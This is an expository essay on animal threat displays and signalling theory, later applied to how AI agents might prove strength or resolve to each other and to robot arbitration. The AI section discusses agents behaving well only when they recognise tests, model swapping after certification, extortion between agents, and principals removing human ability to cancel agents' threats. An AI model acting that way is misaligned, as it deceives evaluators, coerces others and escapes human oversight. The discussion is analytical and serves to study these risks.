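Several theorists, including Peter Hurd and Szabolcs Számadó, rejected the last step of this argument. They argued that a sender must stand to lose something by cheating but may lose nothing by signalling honestly. The threat of eviction restrains coral-dwelling fish in the same way, although evictions hardly ever happen.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gave this objection a general mathematical form. In their model, a sender of quality q uses a signal to ask for an amount z of some resource, and ẑ is the amount that the receiver would want to give a sender of that quality. The sender gets a benefit B(z) from the resource. Signalling also changes its fitness by

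T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − …,

where the omitted terms are of higher order. The second term cancels the gain from asking for slightly more than ẑ, and the next one makes ẑ the best request. The first term, D(q), is what an honest sender pays or receives. It does not depend on the request, so lying cannot change it and it has no effect on the incentive to lie. It can be a cost, zero or even a benefit.

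A signal can also stay honest because senders differ in how much they gain. For instance, a hungry chick benefits more from a meal than a well-fed one, so begging harder can be worthwhile for it even if the effort and risk are the same for both.

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They point out that many signals are both honest and costly, but this doesn't show that the cost makes them honest. They also cite studies that failed to find the predicted costs in standard examples, including the peacock's train. They consider Grafen's model sound but think he misinterpreted it, because the males in it invest efficiently and signal in spite of the cost.

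*A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) presents a broader model, in which a signal starts as a trait that already increases with quality for other reasons. If the trait's best size apart from signalling rises steeply with quality, a weak animal would lose a lot of fitness by matching a strong one, so the strong animal has little need to exaggerate. If it rises gently, imitation does little harm to the weak animal, and strong animals must grow the trait well beyond that size to stand out. Signals can therefore range from cues with no loss of fitness to handicaps that reduce it.

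In this model, an honest signal need not burden the signaller, though the model also explains why some honest signals do. Both sides also accept that relative burdens and benefits matter, so much of their remaining dispute is about what to call a handicap and whether "waste" describes it. The burden a threat display imposes is therefore poor evidence of its honesty. A display that exhausted strong and weak animals equally, and benefited them equally, would not distinguish them however wasteful it was.

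### Can an animal signal resolve?

A toad's body limits its voice, but a bird with little interest in a perch can raise its feathers as high as one that badly wants the perch. Early game theorists, including Maynard Smith, therefore doubted that signals of intent could be stable. Suppose each animal's display in a war of attrition revealed how much it would lose before giving up. The animal with the lower limit would do best to leave at once, sparing both animals a long contest. But a mutant that always displayed a very high limit would win without having to persist, and its descendants would spread until rivals ignored the display.

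Some evidence seemed to support this. *Evolutionary Analysis of Threat and Fighting in the American Coot (Fulica americana)* (Hurd, 1992) describes Caryl's 1979 reanalysis of data from four earlier publications. Some displays reliably came before a retreat, but none reliably came before an attack.

In 1985 Magnus Enquist answered the theoretical objection with a model in which signals cost nothing to produce and bluffing still doesn't pay. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, sets out a version with full payoffs. Two animals compete for a prize. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not its rival's. Both show one of two free marks at the same moment. In an honest population, strong animals show mark A and weak ones mark B, and then they follow these rules:

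- An animal attacks a rival that shows the same mark as its own.
- A weak animal flees from a rival that shows A.
- A strong animal gives a rival that shows B time to leave, and attacks only if it stays.

An animal that comes under attack gets hurt even if it runs away. Suppose the prize is worth 40, a fight between equals costs each of them 10, and an attack by a strong rival costs a weak animal 40. The payoffs to a weak animal are then as follows:

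| A weak animal that | meets a strong rival | meets a weak rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| honestly shows B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| bluffs by showing A | −40 | 40 | 0 |

The honest animal leaves unhurt when it meets a strong rival. Against another weak animal it has an even chance of winning 40 and pays 10 for the fight. The bluffer frightens weak rivals away and takes the whole prize, but strong rivals treat it as an equal and attack immediately. In general, with V as the value of the prize, C₁ as the cost to a weak animal of an attack by a strong one and C₀ as the cost of a fight between equals, bluffing fails if

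C₁ − C₀ > V/2.

Here 30 is more than 20, so honesty is stable. If the loss from a strong rival's attack were only 20, a bluffer would average 10 and honesty would break down. The danger also depends on how common strong animals are. With the original values, bluffing would be worthwhile if they made up less than about 43% of the population, because a bluffer would meet one too rarely.

A strong animal gains nothing by feigning weakness in this population. Weak rivals would attack it instead of fleeing, so it would have to fight for a prize it could have taken unopposed.

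Hurd then gave the mark of strength a production cost and found that this made it less reliable, contrary to what the handicap principle might suggest. Suppose that beating a weak rival costs a strong animal 5. If showing A costs more than 2.5, a strong animal does better to show B and fight, because it can withstand the fight and so has less reason to bear the cost of a signal that avoids one. At costs between 2.5 and 5, honest signalling is stable only if weak animals show A. This result assumes that the mark costs both types the same, so it is consistent with Grafen's condition. Hurd concluded that signals of fighting ability should either be conventional or cost weaker animals more.

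The animals in this example differ in strength, but the marks don't depend on their bodies, so the same reasoning can apply to differences in resolve. An animal that cares little about the prize but signals that it cares a great deal may provoke a rival that does. Leimar and McNamara present Enquist's answer this way. A threat that risks a fight may also be worthwhile for a starving bird but not for a well-fed one, which gains less from winning food.

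### Do riskier threats work better?

Many birds have several threat displays. Enquist and his colleagues argued that this variety can last only if the more effective displays are also more dangerous to use, since otherwise every bird would choose the one that was both safe and effective. They found this pattern in fulmars, a kind of seabird, and later studies found it in several other birds.

Hurd recorded American coots, water birds that defend territories against their neighbours, over two breeding seasons in British Columbia. The coots charge with the head stretched out along the water, rush flapping across the surface, or arch their wings and turn slowly on the spot. For each behaviour, Hurd calculated how often a physical fight followed immediately, then compared this risk with how strongly the behaviour was associated with winning in 439 contests between territory owners. He did not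 find that riskier behaviours were more strongly associated with winning.

About 10% of rushes towards a rival came just before a fight, compared with 1% of charges. Yet charging was at least as closely associated with winning. Winners charged in 281 contests and losers in 79, while winners rushed in 205 and losers in 50. Hurd found no statistically significant rank correlation between a display's risk and its use by winners on any of three measures of risk (−0.04, 0.31 and −0.08).

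These correlations are based on only seven to eleven behaviours, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Success is also hard to measure, because a contest between neighbours at a territorial boundary has no single moment when it is over, whereas at a bird feeder the loser leaves. Hurd summarised his result as losers retreating and winners advancing, but charging may have helped a coot win, or coots that were already winning may have charged. The displays did have some effect, because a coot's next move depended on what its opponent had just done.

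A study of great skuas, another seabird, provided further evidence against signals of intent. In *Communication By Agonistic Displays*, Paton and Caryl tested whether a display gave the receiver information about what the signaller would do next. They found no consistent transfer of information, and the correlations varied between samples.

Leimar and McNamara conclude that more motivated birds tend to use stronger threats, although no model explains the long, varied sequences of displays that observers record. The connection between threats and attacks is weaker, and attacks don't always follow threats in a clear order. But a successful threat makes an attack unnecessary, so counting the attacks that follow threats underestimates how many threats were sincere.

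### Badges of status

A conventional signal has an arbitrary form, and receivers' responses keep it honest, not the resources needed to produce it. The marks in Hurd's example are conventional because the animals could swap A and B without changing anything else. The nearest natural equivalents are badges of status, which are patches of plumage or colour associated with rank. Researchers have studied them in birds including house sparrows, white-crowned sparrows and dark-eyed juncos.

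Dominant Harris's sparrows have more black on the head and throat than subordinates. In the 1970s Sievert Rohwer dyed subordinates to look dominant, but they did not rise in rank, and the genuinely dominant birds persecuted them. In a later experiment, subordinates that received both dye and testosterone did rise. The black badge seems to have helped only birds that could also behave aggressively enough to match it.

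In Hurd's example, a strong animal punishes cheats out of self-interest rather than leaving the task to others, even though punishing them takes effort and may be dangerous. When it meets a rival claiming equal strength, it gets an average payoff of 10 if it attacks and loses 10 if it flees from the rival's attack. It therefore attacks, which makes false claims risky. The same rule makes two honest strong animals fight each other, so this way of keeping signals reliable doesn't eliminate injury.

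Theorists disagree about whether signals that punishment keeps honest count as costly signalling. Two standard surveys exclude them, partly because the punishment itself needs explaining. Fraser, in *Costly signalling theories*, argues that this is no reason to leave them out.

Some animals can adjust their badge during a contest by changing colour. In the lizard study *Dialogues in colour and behaviour*, males matched opponents of the same size in the intensity of their displays and of the yellow on their backs. A male that intensified both would tend to meet a more aggressive response, which could discourage exaggeration. But the matching doesn't show that weak males suffer more from this response.

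The evidence for the most famous badge of status, the black bib of male house sparrows, is weaker than textbooks suggest. In 2018 Alfredo Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues combined published and unpublished data and found that the association between bib size and dominance was small and uncertain.

### Bluffs that persist

Male fiddler crabs have one greatly enlarged claw, which they use to display and fight. In some species, a male that loses this claw grows a lighter, less robust one that resembles the original but is a worse weapon. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024) cites these crabs as an example of dishonest signalling. A newly moulted mantis shrimp cannot fight effectively because its armour is soft, but it may still threaten intruders at its burrow.

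A model that Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons published in 1995 explains how a very weak animal might profit from making a threat. The weak animal is likely to be seriously injured if the threat fails, but it gains more than others if the threat succeeds, because it has little chance of winning any other way. The model predicts that the strongest and the weakest animals will threaten while those in between will not, and that rivals will sometimes give way.

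Receivers may keep respecting a signal even if it is often false. In the numerical example above, a weak animal that stands its ground against a display of strength loses 40 if its rival is strong and gains 10 on average if the rival is bluffing. It should therefore flee unless more than 80% of such displays are false. This caution protects bluffers from weak rivals, so the deterrent to bluffing has to come mainly from strong ones.

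Dashtbali and colleagues modelled how exaggeration evolves. Two males first display at a distance, then make low-intensity physical contact, and finally fight. Either can give way at each of the first two stages. In both versions of the model, a male's perceived fighting ability is (1 + S)B, where B is his body size and S is the size of his signal. In the honest version, the signal is a working weapon, so his real ability is also (1 + S)B. In the dishonest version, his real ability is only B.

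The signals evolved to exaggerated sizes in both versions. Honest signals grew larger because they also helped in fights. Males were about equally willing to escalate in the two versions, so dishonest signals did not produce a noticeably more aggressive population. Because the two versions ran separately, the model does not show in what proportions honest and dishonest animals could live together.

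It does show why receivers don't ignore a dishonest signal. They see only the combination of body and signal, and a male that looks larger usually is larger. In the standard settings, body size varied by up to 40% on either side of the average, and signal size by only 10%. Exaggeration therefore made every male look more formidable without changing their ranking much, and a receiver that ignored appearances would lose useful information about real strength. If rivals could judge body size separately, the deception would be much less effective.

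Dishonest signals were largest when most contests ended at the display stage, so nobody tested them. As losing a fight became more harmful, males at first avoided physical contact, and dishonest signals grew. Beyond a certain point, males were so reluctant to fight that contact seldom escalated. They were then more willing to make contact and assess each other's real strength, and dishonest signals shrank again.

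### Do rivals compare themselves at all?

An honest display of strength can deter a rival only if the rival takes the sender's strength into account. Under mutual assessment, each contestant compares its own fighting ability with its opponent's and leaves when it judges itself the weaker. Under self-assessment, each continues until it reaches its own limit of time, energy or injury. The stronger animal still usually wins because it can continue longer, but its display doesn't persuade the loser to give up.

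Enquist and Olof Leimar developed the main model of mutual assessment, the sequential assessment game. A single exchange gives each animal only a rough idea of their relative strength, much as one measurement gives a poor estimate of an average. Repeated exchanges reduce the error. Unequal rivals soon learn enough to stop, while well-matched ones go on to more strenuous or dangerous behaviour that is also more informative. Contests between male *Nannacara anomala*, a cichlid fish, broadly follow this pattern, as does the progression from roaring to antler fighting in red deer.

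To distinguish the two processes, researchers examine how contest length varies with the loser's strength and the winner's strength separately. Showing that unequal rivals have shorter contests isn't enough, because a very unequal pair usually includes a weak animal, which will reach its own limit early whether or not it has assessed its opponent. Both processes predict longer contests when the loser is stronger, but mutual assessment also predicts shorter ones when the winner is stronger, because the loser realises sooner that it is outmatched. However, a strong winner may also shorten a contest by inflicting injuries faster, which pushes the loser to its own limit.

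Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, combined 80 measurements from 36 species of how contest length relates to the contestants' strength. They expected mutual assessment to be more common where fights are dangerous, because an animal would gain most there from recognising a superior opponent early. They found the reverse. In the 22 species that used weapons during physical contact, contests were longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect. On average, these animals appeared to persist until they reached their own limits.

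The 14 species with less costly contests showed no common pattern. Five fitted self-assessment, five fitted mutual assessment, and four fitted neither.

Massote and colleagues suggest that weapons evolve where losing a fight greatly reduces an animal's chance to breed, and that even an outmatched animal therefore keeps fighting, as male fig wasps do. If so, displays may deter least where fights are most dangerous.

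The result may have another explanation. Massote and colleagues note that animals of some species assess each other while displaying and switch to self-assessment once they use their weapons. In those species, the total length of a contest could mainly reflect the fighting phase. Samples of fights may also miss rivals that leave soon after seeing a larger opponent. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about how animals decide to end a dangerous fight than about whether a display stops one from starting.

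Even vocal contests in deer are difficult to classify. Jennings, Elwood and colleagues (2012), in *Vocal rate as an assessment process during fallow deer contests*, note that winning red deer stags roared more than losers, as mutual assessment predicts, but did not keep to the steady rate that it also predicts. They then studied groaning in 51 fights between fallow bucks in a Dublin park. Winners averaged 3.8 groans a minute and losers 5.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. A buck's rate depended largely on his opponent's behaviour, so the researchers proposed that bucks assess their opponents without comparing them with themselves. This interpretation isn't fully convincing, because a winner's rate was also related to his own rank. Every contest in the sample also led to antler contact, so the study excluded any bucks that left after groaning alone.

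## How could one AI agent prove its strength or resolve to another?

A toad's body makes its croak hard to fake, but AI agents communicate through text and other data, so even a very weak one can claim to be strong. Strength also takes different forms in different disputes. An agent may win because it is better at finding security flaws, has more computing power, or has a principal that can afford to continue for longer. For each kind of evidence, a rival has to consider whether a weaker agent could have produced it just as easily.

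### Signals of capability

The easiest evidence to send is a test score. In the AI company Anthropic's own tests, its model Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a set of problems about exploiting real software flaws, while its Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Test problems can leak into a model's training data, letting it score well by recall, and Anthropic tried to limit this effect. A well-known company would risk its reputation by inventing such figures, but an unknown agent that quotes a score to a rival risks little, so its message is cheap talk, meaning that it takes no resources to send and binds nobody.

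Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) modelled cyber deterrence with a defender that can describe its ability to retaliate but cannot prove it, because they considered verifiable signals unlikely in cyberspace. Signals that take no resources to send can still be honest, as the marks in Hurd's example were, but only if a false claim is likely to provoke a damaging attack.

Solving a task on demand is better evidence, provided that the rival chooses the task. An agent cannot recall the answer to a new problem, and many hard problems have answers that are easy to check. Factoring a very large number can take an enormous amount of work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. A demonstration that the sender chooses is less convincing. The security site flyingpenguin (2026), a harsh critic of Anthropic, reports that independent teams reproduced Mythos's showcase findings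 with much cheaper models. This suggests that a weaker agent could repeat an impressive demonstration, though it doesn't show that the cheaper models were equally capable, because reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering it.

An agent can also prove that someone has spent computing power. A hash function turns any data into a short string of digits, and if the function is a good one, the only known way to get a particular kind of string is to keep trying different inputs. A rival could send a random text and ask for a number that, combined with the text, produces a hash beginning with 40 binary zeros. Finding such a number takes about a trillion attempts on average, but checking it takes only one. Each attempt takes as much computation for a weak agent as for a strong one, so the proof is evidence of a large computing budget, which matters in a contest of endurance but not in one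 that depends on skill.

The remaining option is a certificate from a third party that has tested the agent. A weaker agent cannot forge a secure digital signature, but it might present another system's certificate. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that operators may claim to run one kind of agent while using another. An operator could also have a strong model tested and replace it with a cheaper one afterwards. Hammond and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that could prove how a model was trained or what computation it performed. They also suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations, but an identifier alone would not show which model was producing an agent's messages.

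### Borrowed strength

An agent can appear stronger than it is by passing a rival's challenge to a stronger model and sending back the answer. An old trick in postal chess works the same way. A novice plays White against one grandmaster and Black against another, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other, so both seem to face a very strong opponent. Biologists rarely have to consider this kind of bluff, because an animal such as a toad can't call with another toad's throat.

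An agent that solves a rival's puzzle by consulting a stronger model isn't necessarily bluffing. If it could keep consulting that model throughout a conflict, its answer is good evidence of what the rival would face. The answer is misleading if access to the model is too slow, expensive or restricted for that. For example, the model's owner might let it solve puzzles but not attack another agent's computers, or the agent might be able to pay for one answer but not ten thousand.

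A rival can make it harder for an agent to borrow outside help by setting a strict time limit or many tasks over a long period, much as an hour of roaring tests a stag more severely than a single roar. A stronger check would be for a trusted third party to run the agent on a computer with no outside connection. But the agent would then be without its usual tools, so it might perform differently in the actual dispute.

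### Why showing a capability can destroy it

A state can display its nuclear missiles openly because its rivals have no effective defence against them. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, contrast this with cyberattacks, which often rely on flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Describing such a flaw in enough detail to be convincing may also tell the defender what to repair. They conclude that using cyber capabilities is usually better than threatening to use them.

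Secrecy can also make a conflict more likely. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a state that has secretly disabled part of a rival's nuclear command system. It can't reveal this without losing the advantage, so the rival keeps making threats it can no longer carry out. Two AI agents could be in the same position if one had secretly found a way to shut down the other's servers. Each would expect to win, so neither would have a reason to back down.

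States sometimes reveal secret weapons. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that they are more likely to do so when it may be possible to duplicate the capability and when the rival may be unable to counter it. Jensen writes in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that states might reveal one during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. Because of this last motive, a revealed weapon is uncertain evidence of overall strength.

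An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on national security, proposes deliberately revealing one cyber weapon to a rival. The rival can then repair the flaw the weapon exploits, but the sacrifice suggests that the sender may have other weapons. A weak agent could imitate this by revealing the only flaw it knows.

Cryptography can make it harder for a weak agent to imitate a strong one. A commitment scheme, which *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines formally, lets a sender fix a message without disclosing it and later prove that the message hasn't changed. Anthropic does something similar in its public ledger of software flaws. Before it notifies the software's maintainers, it publishes only a hash of each finding and a date. The hash lets others check later that the details match, but until then it doesn't show that the flaw is real, since a weak agent could hash meaningless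 text just as easily.

A rival could, however, choose some of the hashes at random and ask to see the details. Suppose that an agent publishes 20 hashes and only 10 describe real flaws. The chance that three chosen at random all describe real flaws is (10 × 9 × 8)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 11%. An honest agent would pass every time, and would reveal three flaws and keep 17 secret. The method works only if the agent has many separate capabilities and the rival can't guess the rest from the ones it sees.

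### Tying hands and sinking costs

A capable agent may still be unwilling to fight. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways political leaders can signal resolve. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by spending something upfront that they won't get back. Mobilising troops is the usual example, although it also improves the chance of winning.

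Tying hands can create resolve, whereas a sunk cost can only reveal resolve that an agent already has. Suppose that an agent would lose 5 points by fighting and nothing by backing down, so it would back down if a rival challenged it. If it ties its hands by first arranging to forfeit 8 points for backing down, fighting becomes the better choice. If it instead sinks a cost by throwing away 8 points at the start, it loses 13 points in total by fighting and 8 by backing down, so it would still back down.

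A sunk cost reveals resolve if an agent with less at stake would not pay it. An agent that values a prize at 100 points might spend 30 to persuade a rival to leave, but one that values it at 20 would lose 10 points by doing the same, even if the rival left. The signal fails if the second agent's principal is so rich that 30 points hardly matter, because the spending would then show the principal's wealth rather than the agent's resolve.

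An agent has no voters, so its principal would have to bind the agent in another way, such as a contract with a penalty. A damaged reputation would be a weak penalty if the operator could start a new agent under another name.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) pointed out that Fearon's types differ in two respects: when the sender bears the cost, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does later. Combining these gives two more types. Quek's examples are a foreign nuclear base, which a state must keep paying to maintain, and bomb shelters, which cost money now but reduce the losses from a war. The table gives possible equivalents for AI agents.

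| | The cost stays the same whatever the agent does | The cost depends on what the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays now | Sunk cost: it spends money on a useless computation | Reducible cost: it buys computing time that is useful only if the dispute escalates |
| The agent pays later | Instalment cost: it signs a lease on extra servers that it cannot cancel | Tied hands: it owes a penalty if it backs down |

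Quek tested all four types of signal on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. Each participant saw one type, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10, and judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. All four types made the threat more credible at the high cost, but only the reducible cost did so at the low cost.

The reducible and tied-hands signals in this experiment had the same final payoffs. A country that carried out its threat lost nothing overall, and one that backed down lost 2 or 10. The main difference was that a country using the reducible signal paid in advance. Paying in advance would be an advantage between AI agents, because a rival may have no way to collect a penalty from an operator it can't identify.

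### Promises of restraint

Deterrence also depends on a promise not to attack a rival that withdraws, because a rival that expects an attack either way has little reason to withdraw. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study this problem between states. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first to stop it from getting such AI. They apply Quek's four types of cost, which he had applied to threats, to this promise of restraint.

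Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals that a state will keep a promise of peace. A peaceful state would accept them to avoid being attacked, but so would an aggressive state that planned to break its promise later. The aggressive state has even more to gain, because it expects both to escape the attack and to dominate its rivals afterwards. Neither cost depends on whether the state keeps its word, so accepting it doesn't show which kind of state it is.

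Tied hands and reducible costs both depend on what a state does later. A state could tie its hands by making a public promise that it would suffer for breaking. It could create a reducible cost by placing assets with a third party and recovering them only if it kept the promise. Patell and Guest see two obstacles. The state may become so much stronger that a penalty that seems large today would be trivial, and other states may no longer be able to impose it. The state's aims may also change, which makes even a sincere promise unreliable.

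The argument about sunk costs applies equally to AI agents. An agent that plans to attack later has as much reason as a peaceful one to prevent its rival from attacking now. Changing aims may be a greater problem for agents than for states, because an operator can replace a model or its instructions in minutes. A deposit offers some protection, since the principal loses the money whichever model breaks the promise, but it must exceed the gain from betrayal. A deposit of 30 deters a betrayal worth 20, but is too small if access to more computing power raises the gain to 50.

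If two companies' agents compete for a contract, a bank can hold the deposits and a court can enforce the terms. Most disputes between agents are like this, so they don't raise the fear that a state will outgrow all enforcement.

Patell and Guest also consider removing AI systems' ability to attack altogether. Other states would then have to verify that the known systems lacked the ability and that no hidden system had it. An AI agent's rival would have to verify the same two things about the agent's operator.

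### Commitment through readable code

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts Thomas Schelling's 1956 argument that a player could benefit from binding itself irreversibly to a conditional choice. Programs could make such a commitment by reading each other before they act. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two programmers who each submit a program to decide whether to share disk space. Each would gain most by refusing while the other shared, but they would both do better if both shared than if both refused. His solution is a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise.

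The same idea prevents fights in the Hawk-Dove game. Suppose again that the prize is worth 40 and an injury is worth −100. Two principals each submit a program that displays if the other program is identical and attacks otherwise. Both programs display, and each principal gets 20 on average, up from 12 in the ordinary game. If one principal submits a different program, the other's program attacks it. The different program then loses 30 on average if it fights and gets 0 if it retreats, so neither principal gains by changing. Like Retaliators, the programs deter attacks by threatening to fight back, but they can recognise a hostile opponent before it strikes.

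Requiring two programs' texts to match exactly is fragile, because a single extra space in one text would start a fight. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a more flexible program. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. The small probability of unconditional cooperation prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

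Tennenholtz also proved that readable programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Hawk-Dove example, this minimum is 0, so an arrangement in which one agent always takes the prize and the other always retreats is also stable. Readable code can enforce a settlement, but it doesn't determine which one the agents will choose.

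### Revealing strength without revealing a weakness

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extended this work to agents with private information. In their main example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory. The first country doesn't know whether the second's army is strong, and if it thinks that unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong country would reject. An inspection could prevent the war that would follow, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places was the second country's weak point.

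Suppose the first country would gain 10 from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose 15 from an attack on the wrong place. Without an inspection, it would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. A strong country may therefore refuse to prove its strength and end up at war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a program that reveals its private information only if the other side's program will reveal its own and keep to an agreed settlement, which can rule out the surprise attack. Otherwise, the program withholds the information and punishes the other side. They proved that agents that can disclose conditionally can reach efficient settlements, meaning that no alternative would make one side better off without harming the other. Voluntary inspections can't always achieve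 this.

Letting another agent read a program could expose the information the program is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would examine each other's code and send out only the results. If a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete everything inside it. They acknowledge that current AI systems lack the transparency and the ability to make commitments that the method requires.

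### Why weights are hard to read

An agent that showed a rival its code would have to prove that this code controlled its behaviour. Even then, the rival could learn little by reading a neural network. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what it will do in a new situation just by reading them. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a network's commitments may be implicit in its weights, so agents that different developers trained independently may be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

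Two agents can check that they have identical weights and instructions without understanding either, which may be enough for Tennenholtz's method. But agents working for opposed principals will usually differ, at least in their instructions. A rival could also run a copy of the agent in many simulated disputes. However, if the agent would break its promise in one situation out of a thousand, 500 random tests would miss this about 61% of the time. An agent that recognised the tests could also behave well only during them.

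A more practical approach is to put the commitment in a short, ordinary program outside the agent's neural network. The program could hold a deposit and pay it to the rival if the agent accessed a certain server. Both sides could read the program, and neither would need to predict what the neural network would do. This works only for actions the program can detect and penalties it can impose.

### Races to commit

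Making commitments easier could also make conflict worse. If one agent in the Hawk-Dove game visibly and irreversibly commits to attacking, its rival can either fight and lose 30 on average or retreat and get 0. The rival should retreat, so the first agent takes the whole prize. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both commit before either learns that the other has, they fight.

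The incentive remains strong even when such collisions are common. Suppose that both agents race to commit, that each is equally likely to be first, and that they collide with probability q. Each agent then gets

−30q + 20(1 − q) = 20 − 50q

on average. An agent that waits while its rival commits gets 0. Racing is therefore worthwhile as long as collisions happen less than 40% of the time, although each agent would average 20 if both kept to displays. The pressure to be first also discourages an agent from taking time to learn how strong its rival is, or what the rival would accept.

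Hammond and colleagues call the power to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can support both cooperation and extortion. For instance, a criminal who encrypts a victim's files can more easily collect a ransom if he can guarantee to restore them after payment. Agents might threaten each other in similar ways, such as by hacking a system to restrict its resources. Hammond and colleagues add that cyber attacks could make coercion easier and more widespread if defences don't improve at the same pace. A target can also protect itself by committing never to pay, which gives an extortionist less to gain. But if the extortionist has already committed to carrying out the threat, both suffer.

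*Boomerang*, a proposal for avoiding some of these races, would impose a delay before any commitment became binding. Each agent could then confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others had decided. The agents would have to adopt the rule before the dispute, and it would not stop an agent that could secretly bind itself by other means.

Hammond and colleagues also recommend limits on which commitments AI systems can make, and ways to renegotiate them when circumstances change. They cite the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders could not order it. If a false alarm had triggered it, there would have been little opportunity to stop it. Human supervision doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board.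 Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. Human supervision can also weaken deterrence, because a threat that a person can cancel is less credible. Principals who want their agents' threats to work therefore have a reason to give up the ability to cancel those threats.

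## Has settlement by display worked among robots and simulated agents?

Robots have settled minor disputes by a kind of threat display since 2000, when the roboticist Richard Vaughan and three colleagues simulated a team of robots that moved goods around an office-like building without a central controller. Robots travelling in opposite directions kept meeting in passages too narrow for both. The researchers gave each robot a number called its aggression level. When two robots met, the one showing less aggression backed out and let the other through.

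### Who should back out?

The contests helped the team, but *Rage Amongst the Machines* (Zuluaga, 2005) reports that none of the early rules for setting the levels did better than picking them at random. One of these rules used the amount of free space a robot could see behind it, which affects how easily it can retreat. A random choice already breaks the deadlock, so a rule improves on it only by picking a better winner.

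Zuluaga, a student in Vaughan's laboratory, tried basing a robot's aggression on the work it would waste by giving way. Under one rule, aggression depended on the effort the robot had put into its whole task. In simulations with six robots, this rule beat picking the winner at random only in special circumstances. When two robots meet at a doorway, for instance, it may make no difference to the team which one wins.

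A second rule counted only the time a robot had already spent inside the narrow area, and it worked better. If two robots meet in a ten-metre corridor and one has already covered nine metres, that robot would have to reverse nine metres to give way, while its rival would have to reverse only one. The rule also worked with real robots. But it could still choose badly when a single robot met a queue, because the single robot might win and force the whole queue to back out. Zhang and Vaughan later extended the best earlier rule to dynamic teams of robots and reported better performance than any previous method.

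### When a fixed rank beats a display

In 2012, Mitra and Shell studied when a display is worth the time it takes, in *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*. They used two round, wheeled robots, each 33 centimetres across, which drove repeatedly around separate loops that shared a passage about 53 centimetres wide.

These robots had few sensors, so they displayed by moving. After a collision, each robot backed away by a distance inversely proportional to how far it had come through the passage, then drove forward until the two collided again. The robot that had come farther backed off less, so the next collision tended to happen closer to its rival's entrance. That increased its lead and shortened its next retreat, and the collisions continued until it had pushed the rival out.

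The method worked quickly when the robots met near either end of the passage. When they met in the middle, both had come equally far, so they backed off equally and met again in the same place. Only small errors in their movements eventually separated them, and sometimes the robot that had come less far won. The curve that Mitra and Shell fitted to their measurements implies that a contest took about 6 seconds per metre of passage if the robots met at an end, and about a minute per metre if they met in the middle. Evenly matched animals also tend to have long contests. Long contests were especially wasteful for the robots, because it hardly matters to the team which one reverses when both have come halfway.

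A fixed rank avoids the delay, since the same robot gives way every time. Mitra and Shell compared the two methods in passages 3.35 and 4.7 metres long, averaging three runs of each. The display did worse as the passage got longer. A fixed rank was better when the robots tended to meet near the centre, while the display was better when they met near the ends, where it was quick and the robot with more to lose usually won.

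But a fixed rank can shut one robot out. In a simulation with a 30-metre passage and equally short tasks, the higher-ranked robot finished more than 15 laps while the other made no progress. With the display, they completed almost the same number of laps. When both tasks were somewhat longer, the robots met near the ends of the passage, and the display doubled the lower-ranked robot's laps without greatly reducing the other's. Under the fixed rank, the lower-ranked robot kept giving way, whereas an animal that lost every dispute for life would have a reason to fight desperately, as Grafen argued.

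Mitra and Shell also found a way to shorten displays, which they called "cutting your losses". A robot measures whether it has gained or lost ground since the display began, and leaves if it is losing. After a single measurement, its decision matched the result of the full contest about 90% of the time. Taking more measurements improved accuracy but used up some of the time saved.

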